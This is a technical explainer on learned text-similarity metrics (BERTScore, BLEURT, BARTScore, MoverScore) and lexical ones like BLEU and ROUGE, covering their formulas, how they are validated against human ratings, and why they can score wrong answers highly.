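# BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore: how learned similarity metrics score generated answers, and how far they agree with human raters

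## Scoring a generated answer against a reference

BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore are automatic metrics for evaluating computer-generated text. Each uses a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of a language from a large body of text. The model scores how close a generated text, the *candidate*, comes to a *reference*, a text that a person wrote or approved. Their developers published the metrics between 2019 and 2021 and tested them mostly on translations, summaries and image captions. Other researchers then used them to grade answers to questions. Automatic metrics are attractive because they save human work. Lin's *ROUGE*, the paper that introduced an older and still common metric, estimates that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries at a large research contest would take over 3,000 hours.

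*KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of a similarity metric giving a wrong answer a high score. The question, from the MS MARCO dataset, asks how many steps a hypothesis test involves, and the accompanying passage gives the number as four. The reference answer is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test." A model answered "There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test." On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the model's answer 0.063, while ROUGE-L, a metric based on words shared in the same order, gave it 0.713.

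ROUGE-L measures *similarity* between the candidate and the reference, and these two sentences are alike in nearly every word. The raters judged *correctness*, which depends on the question and the facts, and here on a single word. A third criterion is *preference*, the choice a reader makes between two answers. "Four" and a paragraph that explains each of the four steps are both correct, but many readers would prefer one to the other. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind reference-based scoring, that a text closer to the reference is better. This assumption is false for the seven-step answer, which nearly matches the reference but is wrong.

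### Counting shared words

A lexical metric counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. The simplest is exact match. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring rules became standard, defines it as the percentage of candidates identical to any one of the references, ignoring punctuation and articles. The same paper defines token F1, which treats each text as an unordered bag of words (tokens). Precision $P$ is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, and

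$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Where a question has several references, the highest F1 counts.

BLEU comes from machine translation and is a kind of precision. It measures the share of the candidate's *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that also appear in the reference, and each n-gram in the reference can match only once. The usual version takes the geometric mean of these precisions for $n$ from 1 to 4; BLEU-1 uses only single words. Because a very short candidate could easily reach high precision, BLEU multiplies the result by a penalty, $e^{1-r/c}$, when the candidate's length $c$ is below the reference's length $r$.

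ROUGE comes from summarisation and leans towards recall. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the candidate gives $P$, dividing it by the length of the reference gives $R$, and the score is

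$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{R+\beta^2P},$$

where a $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight. For the seven-step answer the longest common subsequence has six words ("steps involved in a hypothesis test"), so $P = 6/9$ and $R = 6/8$. Setting $\beta = 1.2$ reproduces the published 0.713.

It is instructive to run the same formulas on a correct answer to the same question, the one word "Four".

| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
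|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are seven steps involved in a hypothesis test | No | 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Four | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

Three of the four metrics put the wrong answer far ahead, and exact match rejects both.

Word overlap therefore fails in two directions. The first is that it rejects good answers that are worded differently from the reference. In an example from *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019), the question is who comes to pick up a package, the reference is "drug dealers" and the candidate is "two men". The story makes clear that these are the same people, and the human rating is 5 out of 5, but ROUGE-L is 0 because the two answers share no words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be understood without a story. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU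 is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". People also word their answers differently from each other. When the *SQuAD* team scored one person's answers against those of others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches arose because one person included a phrase that another left out ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough").

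Overlap metrics can also give too much credit to near-copies with one decisive word wrong. Chen and colleagues report a question whose reference is "tip B". The candidate "tip A" has a human rating of 1 out of 5 but an F1 of 0.66. One shared word out of two should give only 0.5, but the scoring script probably deletes articles and treats the letter A as one, which leaves "tip" to be compared with "tip B". Word order causes a similar problem. Lin compares two candidates with the reference "police killed the gunman" and computes a ROUGE-L of 0.75 for "police kill the gunman" and 0.5 for "the gunman kill police", which swaps killer and victim. ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, gives both candidates the same score.

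More references would reduce the first failure, since a paraphrase would have more chances to match. But most datasets supply only one, according to *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026). More references would do little about the second failure, because "seven" differs from "four" however the right answer is phrased. Lee and colleagues address that failure by giving the decisive words more weight. The older metrics are still more common. In the papers that Becker and colleagues retrieved systematically, BLEU appears in 69 and ROUGE in 46, compared with 13 for BERTScore, 4 for BLEURT and 3 for BARTScore.

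### Three ways to use a language model

A learned similarity metric replaces the counting of identical words with something that a trained model computes. Two of the model's products matter here.

One is the *contextual embedding*. The model turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text, so that "bank" has different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Such a list is a vector, and the usual measure of closeness between two vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

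$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar embeddings, which is why "imported" can match "foreign". But similar embeddings do not guarantee the same meaning. Oliva and colleagues warn that a sentence and its negation may have similar representations.

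The other product is a *probability*. A language model that writes text does so piece by piece, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces that actually occur gives the probability of a whole text $y$, here given another text $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

If the three pieces of a text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36. The product of many probabilities becomes tiny, so metrics add their logarithms instead, which gives a negative score (−1.02 here, with natural logarithms). A score closer to zero means the text is more probable.

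The three metrics put these products to use in different designs, which Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, set side by side:

- BERTScore **matches embeddings**. It pairs each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averages the cosines. This keeps the precision and recall of the lexical metrics and only relaxes what counts as a match.
- BLEURT **predicts human ratings**. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, start from a set of triples (a reference, a candidate, and the rating a person gave) and train a model to produce the rating from the two texts.
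- BARTScore **computes a generation probability**. It asks how probable the candidate is given the reference, or the reverse, on the idea that a good candidate is easy to generate from a good text.

Only BLEURT needs human ratings for training. These ratings let it learn what raters care about, but also tie it to the kinds of text and rating it was trained on. In their reference-based form, all three metrics take only the candidate and the reference as input, not the question or the passage. This is a handicap with "two men" and "drug dealers", because the information that makes the answer right is in the story, not in either string.

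### Testing a metric against people

Researchers test a metric by collecting human ratings of many candidates, scoring the same candidates with the metric, and measuring how well the two sets of scores correlate. This is called *meta-evaluation*. It is done at two levels, and the difference between them matters a great deal for grading answers.

At the *segment level*, researchers check whether a metric gives higher scores to the individual texts that people rate higher. At the *system level*, they average the scores of all texts from each system and check whether the metric ranks the systems in the same order as human raters. Averaging cancels errors, so a metric that scores one answer too low and the next too high may still get the average about right. This makes even weak metrics look strong at the system level. On German-to-English translations from 2018, Zhang and colleagues report a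 system-level Pearson correlation of 0.97 for BLEU. For single sentences from the same year's data, Sellam and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.32 for BLEU's sentence-level version. The two statistics are on different scales, but that alone would hardly explain such a large gap. System-level agreement may be enough for choosing between two systems, but marking individual answers right or wrong requires segment-level agreement.

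Three correlation coefficients are in common use, all running from −1 to 1. *Pearson* measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line: it is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Spearman* is Pearson applied to ranks, so it asks only whether one score rises with the other. *Kendall* looks at pairs. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders; with no ties,

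$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Suppose people rank three answers 1, 2, 3 and the metric ranks them 1, 3, 2. Both put the first answer above the other two, but they disagree about the order of the second and third. They therefore agree on two of the three pairs, so $C = 2$, $D = 1$ and $\tau = 1/3$. For the same rankings, Spearman is 0.5 and the share of correctly ordered pairs is 2/3, which is one reason to check which statistic each study uses before comparing their figures.

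With only three items, Kendall's tau can take just four values: 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, has a system-level table in which every entry for a single task is 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33. Such entries are weak evidence about the metrics, because ranking one of the three pairs in the wrong order lowers tau from 1.00 to 0.33, and a metric that ordered three systems at random would reach 1.00 one time in six.

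The choice of correlation coefficient also affects which metric ranks higher. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show in *Ties Matter* that Pearson is higher for a noisy metric with a roughly linear relation to the human scores, while Kendall is higher for one with perfect order but a curved relation. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. In their example, adding one extreme point raises it to 0.99, while Kendall is 0.82.

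Kendall's $\tau$ handles ties poorly, and ties are frequent when people simply label answers right or wrong. If 70 of 100 answers are right and 30 are wrong, 2,850 of the 4,950 pairs are tied in the human labels. A metric that scores every right answer above every wrong one, and never gives two answers the same score, would get only 0.65 under the common variant $\tau_b$, which corrects for ties, but 1 under a variant that drops tied pairs. Deutsch and colleagues found that the main annual contest for translation metrics had switched between variants over the years. They propose measuring the share of all pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly scores as equal.

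### People as the yardstick

A metric's correlation with human ratings means little if the raters disagree with one another. When the ratings are partly noise, even a perfect metric's correlation with them will be below 1, and agreement between raters gives an idea of how high a metric could reasonably score. Lee and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, then removed up to five outlying ratings per answer and averaged the rest. On the MS MARCO answers, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.817. That is high, but the filtering must have raised it by removing disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' study, two of the researchers did all the rating, and their scores correlated at 0.95 or more on all three datasets. Two researchers who designed a study together are likely to agree more than strangers would. The 2023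 translation data analysed in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) allow a more direct check, because they include two further rounds of human annotation collected to measure agreement. Becker and colleagues found that relatively few studies report any agreement figure.

"Correlates with human judgement" can also mean different things, depending on what the raters were asked to judge. Lee and colleagues asked about correctness. Chen and colleagues asked how closely a candidate captures the same information as the reference, which is nearer to similarity, although for a short factual answer the two are mostly the same. Other studies collect preferences by asking raters which of two texts is better. Yuan and colleagues list seven qualities that people rate in their test data: informativeness, relevance, fluency, coherence, factuality, coverage of the reference's content, and adequacy (whether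 a translation keeps the meaning). Factuality and adequacy come close to correctness, but none of the seven is whether a text answers a question correctly.

### From a correlation to a verdict

Even a perfect correlation with human ratings of correctness would not show that a particular score means "correct". Suppose people rate three answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and a metric scores them 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all exactly 1, yet the answer that scored 0.90 is completely wrong. Shifting or stretching a metric's scale does not change these correlations, so Zhang and colleagues could rescale BERTScore to make its narrow range easier to read without affecting its correlation with human ratings.

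Turning scores into verdicts requires a *threshold*, a score above which an answer counts as correct. The natural way to test the verdicts is by their accuracy, the share of answers on which the verdict matches the human label. (Yuan and colleagues use "accuracy" for the share of pairs in which a factual text outscores a non-factual one, which requires no threshold.) Choosing a threshold requires labelled answers, and the threshold may not carry over to other questions or longer answers. Sometimes no threshold works, as in the table above, where any ROUGE-L threshold low enough to accept "Four" also accepts the seven-step answer.

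A single threshold also requires that a score mean the same thing for every question. Many meta-evaluations do not test this. In translation, researchers have usually computed the correlation separately for each source sentence, across its competing translations, and then averaged the results. A metric can do well on that test even if its scores for one question all lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and its scores for another all lie between 0.8 and 0.9. For grading, the correlation across all answers to all questions is more informative.

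Accuracy depends on the proportion of answers that are correct. Chen and colleagues collected 500 answers to questions from ROPES, a dataset whose questions usually offer two possible answers, after excluding answers that matched the reference exactly. About 400 of the 500 received the lowest rating. If only that rating counts as wrong, a threshold too high for any answer to pass would be about 80% accurate on this set, even though it would identify none of the correct answers.

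## BERTScore: matching words by their embeddings

Zhang and colleagues named BERTScore after BERT, the language model that supplied its first contextual embeddings. For English, they use RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to BERT. BERTScore needs no training of its own and runs fast. In their test, one graphics card scored 192.5 sentence pairs a second.

### From two texts to one score

The software first splits both texts into word pieces. Common words stay whole, while a word outside the model's vocabulary becomes several frequent character sequences. Let $x_1,\dots,x_k$ be the pieces of the reference $x$, and $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_l$ the pieces of the candidate $\hat{x}$. The model processes each text separately and turns each piece into an embedding, which the software scales to length 1. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then their inner product $\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$.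 The software computes this for each pair of reference and candidate pieces, which gives $k \times l$ similarities.

Next, it matches each piece to the most similar piece of the other text. The average of these best similarities over the reference's pieces is the recall, and the average over the candidate's pieces is the precision:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j.$$

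F1 combines precision and recall by the same formula as token F1. The matching is *greedy*, meaning that each piece gets its best match regardless of the other pieces, so several pieces can share the same match. Word order influences the score only through the embeddings. Recall tends to fall when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision tends to fall when the candidate adds something. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, which was the most reliable of the three in their translation tests.

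Take the reference "four steps" and the candidate "seven steps". The similarities below are illustrative, not the output of a real model.

| | seven | steps |
|---|---|---|
| **four** | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| **steps** | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The best match for "four" is "seven", with a similarity of 0.90, and the best match for "steps" is "steps", with 0.98. The latter is below 1 because the two occurrences of "steps" have different neighbouring words, which makes their embeddings slightly different. Recall is $(0.90+0.98)/2 = 0.94$. Precision uses the same two matches, so precision and F1 are also 0.94.

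The wrong number lowers the score very little, and BERTScore rates this pair higher than token F1, which would be 0.5. "Four" and "seven" occur in similar contexts, just as "foreign" and "imported" do, and cosine similarity does not distinguish a synonym from an alternative that would make the answer false. The mistake has even less effect in a longer answer. If seven of the eight words in a reference have a best match of 0.98 and the other has one of 0.90, recall is 0.97.

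Real scores show the same pattern. In an example from Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, the documentation for a second implementation of the metric, the candidate "general kenobi" gets an F1 of 0.9961 against the reference "master kenobi", even though one of the two words is different.

Zhang and colleagues found such cases among real translations too. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human rating and once by BERTScore. One translation mentions a lack of knowledge of English where the reference says German. People ranked it 558th, almost last, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation has Tuesday instead of Monday, and people ranked it 413th while BERTScore ranked it 135th. BERTScore can also rank a translation much lower than people do. People ranked a translation that gives a man's height as 1.80 metres 124th, but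 BERTScore ranked it 551st because the reference has "5ft 11in". The developers chose these examples because the two rankings disagreed, so the examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

### Giving rare words more weight

In the formulas above, "a" and "hypothesis" count equally. An optional setting weights each piece by its *inverse document frequency* (idf), which is high for pieces that occur in few of the references. With $M$ references in the test set, the weight of a piece $w$ is

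$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}\right),$$

and recall becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\mathrm{idf}(x_i)\,\max_{j}\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\sum_{i}\mathrm{idf}(x_i)}.$$

Precision changes in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 references contain "four" and 100 contain "steps". With natural logarithms, the weights are 3.91 and 2.30, and recall for "seven steps" drops from 0.94 to 0.93. No weighting could bring it below 0.90, the similarity between "four" and "seven", because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. Idf can therefore reduce the problem only slightly when the two words have such similar embeddings.

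Rarity is also an imperfect guide to importance. If half the references in a test set contain "yes", the word gets a weight of only 0.69, although in an answer such as "Yes, in most states" it may determine whether the answer is correct. Because the weights come from the references, the same pair of texts can get different scores in different test sets. Zhang and colleagues warn on their software package's page that idf becomes unreliable when there are few references. In their experiments, idf weighting sometimes helped slightly on translation and clearly helped on image captions, but they leave it off by default.

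### Rescaling

A score of 0.94 looks excellent, but most scores look excellent. According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's developers, scores with RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the geometry of the embeddings is responsible. Their remedy is to measure how high unrelated sentences score and treat that level as zero. For each language and model, they draw sentences from a large collection of web text, pair them at random, and average the BERTScores of the pairs. Their paper gives the number of pairs as one million; the later note describes a million sentences grouped into half a million pairs. Either number is ample for estimating an average. If the baseline is $b$, the rescaled score is

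$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}.$$

With a baseline of 0.85, the 0.94 for "seven steps" becomes $0.09/0.15 = 0.60$. A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a score of 1 stays 1. Precision, recall and F1 each have their own baseline.

Rescaling lowers the average score of the German-to-English translations in the 2018 contest data from 0.9311 to 0.5758. Rankings and correlations with human ratings stay the same because the formula is linear. A rescaled score of 0.60 does not mean that the answer is 60% correct. Anyone who uses a threshold must also convert it. With the same baseline, a raw threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a rescaled threshold of 0.33, so applying either one to the other kind of score would give very different results.

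### Where human judgement enters

BERTScore does not take the question as input. If the reference is "Paris" and the candidate is "the French capital", the score is the same whether the question was where two people met or what the city is called, although the candidate answers only the first question well. BERTScore also does not check facts. The language model may have learned facts about the world during pretraining, but they can affect the score only through the embeddings.

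Zhang and colleagues used human ratings to choose the layer. A model like RoBERTa-large processes text in successive layers, each of which produces its own set of embeddings, and BERTScore normally uses just one set. The team computed BERTScore at every layer and compared the scores with human ratings of translations from the 2016 contest (WMT16). Scores from the middle and upper-middle layers agreed best with the ratings, and agreement dropped markedly in the final layers. The selected layer is the 9th of 12 for the base version of BERT, the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, and the 7th of 24 for the large version of XLNet. The package page also recommends models by their agreement with the same ratings. Because the ratings are of translations, the procedure doesn't tune the metric to judge whether an answer is correct.

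The best layer for translation may not be the best for other texts. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) repeats the search for speech recognition, comparing scores from every layer of several models with human judgements of transcripts. The best layer again depended strongly on the model, and the paper recommends treating the layer as an important setting. For grading answers, that would mean choosing the layer on a small set of answers that people have labelled for correctness, separate from the set used to report results.

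### Why two BERTScores may not be comparable

The BERTScore package supports about 130 models, and the choice of model matters most for the scale of the scores. The default for English is still RoBERTa-large, but the developers recommend DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, which agrees better with human ratings. Users who switch will get different scores for the same texts than users who keep the default.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the scale can shift. One English-to-German translation system has a raw F1 of 0.867, and a German-to-English system has 0.943. After rescaling, the two are almost level, at 0.656 and 0.664, so most of the raw gap reflects the scale and not the translations. The figures imply a baseline of about 0.61 for the German texts and 0.83 for the English ones, which the team scores with different models. Rescaling helps with such comparisons, but it aligns only the average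 score for random pairs and the score for identical texts. Two models can still spread the scores between those points quite differently.

Using multiple references also raises scores. The standard procedure is to score the candidate against each reference and keep the highest score. This suits questions, where matching one acceptable answer should be enough, but each added reference can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared model answers with all the direct replies to Reddit questions, a median of 14 per question. As a control, it also compared each question's replies with an answer to a different question. These mismatched answers had an average rescaled F1 of 0.138, whereas random pairs should score near 0. Taking the highest of many scores is a likely cause, though forum replies may also resemble each other more than random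 web sentences do. The study used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of the default 17, which makes its figures even harder to compare with others.

Papers that use BERTScore differ in nearly all of these respects. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses the base version of BERT to compare research summaries. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) uses a DeBERTa model and reports only recall. Its printed formula sums the similarities without dividing by the number of words, which would favour longer texts, but the standard software it cites takes the average. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) uses two models because some of the peer reviews it compares are too long for the first.

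BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 pieces, two of which are special markers, and the package cuts off everything after the 510th. An error near the end of a long answer may therefore not affect the score. The package page lists smaller technical details that can also change the score: a faster version of the program that splits words, different versions of the underlying software library and, with RoBERTa, double spaces in the text.

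The package prints a code that shows which model, layer, weighting, software versions and rescaling were used, and the developers ask users to report it. The code does not record the number of references, or whether a paper's main score is precision, recall or F1.

*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. It found that 57.3% of the papers from the larger conference and 66.2% of those from the smaller one gave no implementation details for any metric, even in an appendix. BERTScore was among the more popular metrics, with 40 uses compared with 95 for BLEU.

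### Can others reproduce the published results?

BERTScore's published results can be reproduced when the settings are known. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, re-ran the evaluations of four metrics, using the original code and data where they could. For BERTScore, the correlations with human ratings of 2018 translations came within about 0.003 of the published values. The three other metrics had serious problems, including missing code and undocumented preparation of the texts. One of them, SentSim, builds partly on BERTScore. Its evaluation script read the wrong column of a data file and correlated the metric with the translation system's own probabilities instead of the human ratings. With the right column, the average correlation of its BERTScore-based version fell from 0.498 to 0.454, and its correlation for English-to-German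 translation fell from 0.484 to 0.062.

Chen, Belouadi and Eger also found that BERTScore was not very sensitive to the source of its idf weights. Weights from randomly chosen sets of 2,000 English segments worked almost as well as the original ones. Removing very common words such as "the" before matching, which standard BERTScore does not do, had a much larger effect in English and Chinese. Across the metrics and tasks they tested, removing these words mostly lowered agreement with the human ratings.

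The successful reproduction is good evidence that BERTScore's published correlation with translation raters' judgments is real. But correlations can be stable even when the scores are on different scales, so the reproduction doesn't show that a BERTScore of 0.91 in one paper is comparable with a 0.89 in another.

### MoverScore and optimal transport

Greedy matching is not the only way to compare two sets of embeddings. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, use *optimal transport*, which treats each text as a quantity of weight spread over its words and asks how cheaply one distribution can turn into the other. Let $f_i$ be the weight of word $i$ in one text and $g_j$ the weight of word $j$ in the other, with each set of weights adding up to 1. Moving weight from $i$ to $j$ costs $C_{ij}$, the distance between their embeddings, and $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved. The distance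 between the texts is

$$\min_{T \ge 0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}T_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}=f_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=g_j.$$

The constraints prevent one reference word from taking all the matches. Suppose the reference is "four steps" and the faulty candidate is "steps steps". Under greedy matching, both candidate words match "steps", so precision is high. With equal weights, transport has to send half of the candidate's weight to "four", which increases the distance. BERTScore also penalizes the fault, but through recall, because "four" has no close match in the candidate. This may be why the two methods differ so little in practice. In a comparison that used the same BERT layer for both, Zhao and colleagues found that transport did better than greedy precision or recall alone but was on a par with F1.

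MoverScore's reported advantage over BERTScore comes mostly from further training of its BERT model rather than from transport. On translations into English from 2017, Zhao and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.743 for MoverScore and 0.719 for BERTScore. The 0.743 comes from a BERT model further trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary BERT embeddings, MoverScore reaches 0.725, so the further training accounts for 0.018 of the 0.024 difference. When Chen, Belouadi and Eger ran both metrics on the same ordinary BERT model, both averaged 0.718. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent gain from adding transport to BERTScore.

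A better matching scheme would not solve the problem of "four" and "seven", because their embeddings are so close that matching one to the other would lower the score only slightly. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem with short texts from dialogue systems, such as hotel descriptions. No metric they tested, including their own, reached even a moderate correlation with the human ratings. They suspect that the embeddings represent names and numbers poorly, and these are often the words that matter in short factual answers.

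## BLEURT: training a model to predict human ratings

In BERTScore, a fixed formula determines how much a mismatch lowers the score. BLEURT, which Sellam and colleagues developed at Google Research, learns this from people's ratings of translations. If raters give lower ratings for wrong numbers, and the training data contain enough examples, the model can in principle learn to do the same, even when the wrong and correct numbers have similar embeddings. The name stands for "Bilingual Evaluation Understudy with Representations from Transformers", after BLEU and the type of neural network that BERT belongs to.

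### From two texts to a predicted rating

BLEURT joins the reference and the candidate into one sequence, and BERT processes them together. Unlike in BERTScore, the comparison happens inside the model, because the embedding of "seven" in the candidate can depend on "four" in the reference. BERT also places a special marker at the start of the sequence. The marker's embedding, $\mathbf{v}$, serves as a summary of the whole pair, and a linear layer turns it into one number, the predicted rating:

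$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{v} + b.$$

In the larger of the two original versions, which has 24 layers, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{W}$ each contain 1,024 numbers. The smaller version has 12 layers and 768 numbers. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$, $b$ and all of BERT's own parameters to reduce the average squared error over $N$ rated pairs:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the human rating of pair $i$.

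With this loss, the model can overrate translations that contain rare errors. When it cannot tell certain pairs apart, it minimizes the loss by predicting their average rating. Suppose ten translations produce nearly the same summary vector. Raters gave nine of them 0.8, but the tenth has a wrong number and got −1.2. The best single prediction is the average, 0.6, so the faulty translation gets a good score. To do better, the model needs enough examples of such errors to learn summary vectors that separate faulty translations from good ones.

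### Practice on altered sentences

For their test on the 2017 translation contest, Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 human-rated translations for training and validation, which is very few for a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. They therefore trained BLEURT in three stages. They started with a downloaded copy of BERT, which had already been pretrained to fill in missing words. They then trained it on millions of artificial examples, and finally on the human ratings.

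For this middle stage they took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions, using three techniques:

- *Mask filling* hides up to 15 words, either scattered or in a row, and lets BERT fill the gaps. The result is usually fluent but may mean something else. "Four steps" could come back as "seven steps".
- *Back-translation* sends a sentence through a translation system into another language and back into English. This mostly yields paraphrases, along with some realistic translation mistakes.
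- *Word dropping* deletes random words, sometimes all of them, from about 30% of the altered sentences. It prepares the model for systems that break off early or produce nothing.

Nobody rated these pairs. Existing metrics and models supplied the targets, and BLEURT learned to predict them all from the same summary vector.

| Target | Values per pair | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1 | Shared word sequences |
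| ROUGE | 3 | Precision, recall and F-score of shared word sequences |
| BERTScore | 3 | Precision, recall and F1 of matched embeddings |
| Back-translation likelihood | 4 | How probable each text is as a round-trip translation of the other, through French and through German |
| Entailment | 3 | Probabilities that the original implies the altered text, contradicts it, or does neither |
| Back-translation flag | 1 | Whether back-translation or mask filling produced the altered text |

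The back-translation likelihood needs some explanation. Let $z$ be the original sentence and $\tilde{z}$ the altered one. The exact probability of reaching $\tilde{z}$ from $z$ through French is a sum over every possible French sentence, which no computer could calculate. The team kept only the most probable French translation, $z^{*}_{\mathrm{fr}}$, and divided by the length of the altered sentence:

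$$\tau = \frac{\log P_{\mathrm{fr}\to\mathrm{en}}(\tilde{z}\mid z^{*}_{\mathrm{fr}})}{|\tilde{z}|}.$$

If the altered sentence is a likely translation of the original's French version, the two sentences probably mean the same thing. That probability should drop when "four" becomes "seven", because "seven" is an unlikely translation of "quatre". A good entailment classifier should likewise label the pair a contradiction. But BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore would all stay high if the rest of a long sentence were unchanged. The targets therefore conflict on the errors that matter most in short factual answers.

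Each target has its own linear layer and its own loss. For BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the likelihoods, the loss is the squared error divided by the number of values, so that ROUGE's three values do not count three times as much as BLEU's one. Entailment and the flag use cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting categories, which is high when the model gives the right category a low probability. The total is a weighted sum over nine tasks, since each of the four likelihoods counts as one:

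$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\,\bar{L}_k.$$

Here $\bar{L}_k$ is the average loss of task $k$ over all the artificial pairs, and $w_k$ is the task's weight. Sellam and colleagues tried various weights and kept those that gave the best agreement with human ratings on validation data. To limit the search, they used one weight for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, another for the likelihoods, and a third for entailment and the flag. Human judgements of translations therefore had some influence on the artificial stage too.

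The artificial stage ran for 800,000 steps of 32 pairs, about four passes through the data, although most of the benefit came in the first half. Training on human ratings took another 40,000 steps. The artificial stage helped most when there were few ratings. It raised the larger model's average Kendall correlation from 0.598 to 0.625 on the 2017 contest, but only from 0.332 to 0.338 on the 2019 contest, for which the team had 147,691 ratings.

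### Which targets helped

Sellam and colleagues used the 2017 data to test which targets were useful. They trained versions of BLEURT with a single target in the middle stage and compared them with a version that skipped the stage. They also removed one target at a time from the full set. BERTScore, entailment and back-translation likelihood improved agreement with the raters, and removing them made it worse. BLEU and ROUGE reduced agreement.

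BLEURT's developers suggest, plausibly, that training on targets that correlate poorly with human judgement can teach the model the wrong thing. They still kept BLEU and ROUGE as targets. Removing them might have slightly improved results on the 2017 data, but the developers thought it might hurt on future tasks where word overlap does track human ratings. The experiment measured agreement only with translation raters. The targets could rank differently on correctness labels for answers, where I would expect entailment to matter more, because an answer that contradicts a correct reference is usually wrong.

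### Training on poor translations, testing on good ones

Translation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may have to rank much better translations from 2019. Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, call this *quality drift*. The BLEURT team simulated it with the 2017 data, whose ratings are especially reliable. They sorted the translations by rating into ten bins of equal size, from $B = 1$ (worst) to $B = 10$ (best). A translation entered the training set with probability $1/B^{\alpha}$ and the test set with probability $1/(11-B)^{\alpha}$.

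The skew factor $\alpha$ controls how hard the test is. At $\alpha = 0$, the data are unchanged. At $\alpha = 1$, the training set keeps all of the worst bin but only a tenth of the best. At $\alpha = 3$, it keeps an eighth of the second-worst bin and a thousandth of the best, so about five in six training examples come from the worst tenth of the translations. The team varied the skew of the training and test sets independently.

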